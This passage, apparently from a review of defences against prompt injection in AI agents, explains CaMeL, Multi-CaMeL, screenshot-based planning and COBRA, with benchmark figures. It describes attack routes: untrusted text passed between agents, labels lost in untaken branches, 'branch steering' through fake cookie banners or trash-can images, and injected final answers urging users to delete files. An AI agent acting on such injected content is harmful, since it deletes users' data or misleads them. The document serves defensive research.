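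This is difficult partly because the privileged model must write its program before any data arrives. An ordinary agent can examine a tool's result before choosing its next step, but the privileged model needs a description of the result's format in advance. The researchers therefore added a description of each tool's output to the instructions. They consider this a modest, one-time job for each set of tools.

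### When agents pass instructions to each other

The few attacks that succeeded when each agent ran CaMeL all worked the same way. One agent passed untrusted text to another as part of a request. The second agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the attacker's words and included them in the plan.

A picture instruction could take the same route. One agent might read a web page and describe its icons as "delete the file". An orchestrating agent might then include that description in a request to a file-management agent, which would receive a plain written instruction with no label showing that it came from a web page.

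Peters-Gill and colleagues block this route with Multi-CaMeL, which splits every message between agents into two parts. One part is the instruction, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads and which must not depend on any tool's output. The other is data from tools, which keeps its labels. The interpreter enforces this separation, so it doesn't depend on a model following a rule.

Labels can also go missing inside a single agent. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that these guarantees hold only where labels are tracked, and gives examples from CaMeL. In one, the program doesn't take a branch, so the interpreter never labels the value that the branch would have changed. For example, a program might set a variable to "no" and change it to "yes" only if a web page contains a certain word. If the word is missing, the variable stays at "no". That value still depends on the page, but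 it doesn't carry the page's label because the instruction that would have attached it never ran.

### Agents that work from screenshots

CaMeL is harder to apply to an agent that operates a computer through its screen. Such an agent normally processes a new screenshot before each click, but CaMeL's planner must never receive one. Foerster and colleagues solve this by having the planner write a plan in advance with branches for many possible screens. A quarantined model then checks the actual screen for details such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and the interpreter follows the matching branch.

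These plans average 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. The system used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent.

The researchers report keeping up to 57% of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. That is 62 of 109 tasks, apparently the ones that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the protection, and a task counted as solved if any of five attempts worked. With a single attempt, the protected system solved only 31 of the 109, or 28.4%.

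Plans with many branches also create a weakness. An attacker can't add an action, but a misleading screen may lead the quarantined model to choose a harmful branch that the plan already contains. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement looks like a cookie banner, so the agent clicks through to the attacker's site. A picture of a trash can on a page could similarly lead the agent to delete files if the plan included a branch for that.

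Zingrillo and colleagues built a defence called COBRA, which restricts each branch to particular websites, operations and values before the agent receives any untrusted content. If the user's request lacks a critical value and no approved source can supply it, COBRA prompts the user for it during planning. The user therefore answers before the attacker's page can influence the question.

On the researchers' own benchmark, COBRA stopped all 199 attacks. The 74 attacks that could also run against simpler agents succeeded 89.5% of the time against a system with only a privileged and a quarantined model, and 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent. COBRA kept 97% of the two-model system's performance on harmless tasks and wrongly intervened in four of 138 harmless cases. The 97% doesn't account for any performance the two-model system had already lost compared with an unrestricted agent.

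COBRA enforces its limits on web requests and calls to external tools, so it doesn't protect against on-screen actions that produce neither. For example, if the agent dragged a local file to the desktop's trash can, COBRA's network checks would have no request to examine.

### Harmful answers without a tool call

Controls on tools don't protect the user from a bad answer. Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL tracks the data that goes into tools but doesn't inspect the agent's final answer to the user. In the deletion example, the quarantined model could return a summary that ends, "Your notes are out of date, so delete notes.txt." If the user follows this advice, they delete the file themselves, and the agent never calls a deletion tool.

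An injected picture might also make a summary leave out a warning, recommend a particular product or give a wrong price. The risk is real for written commands, since Qwen3-VL-8B usually replaced its whole answer when text in an image instructed it to.

Tallam and Miller propose checking every answer for suspicious links, phrases that try to override instructions, and contradictions with the user's task. They don't report testing this check. It might catch the advice to delete notes.txt, since the user asked only for a summary. It would have more trouble with a wrong price, which it could detect only by comparing the price with a reliable source.
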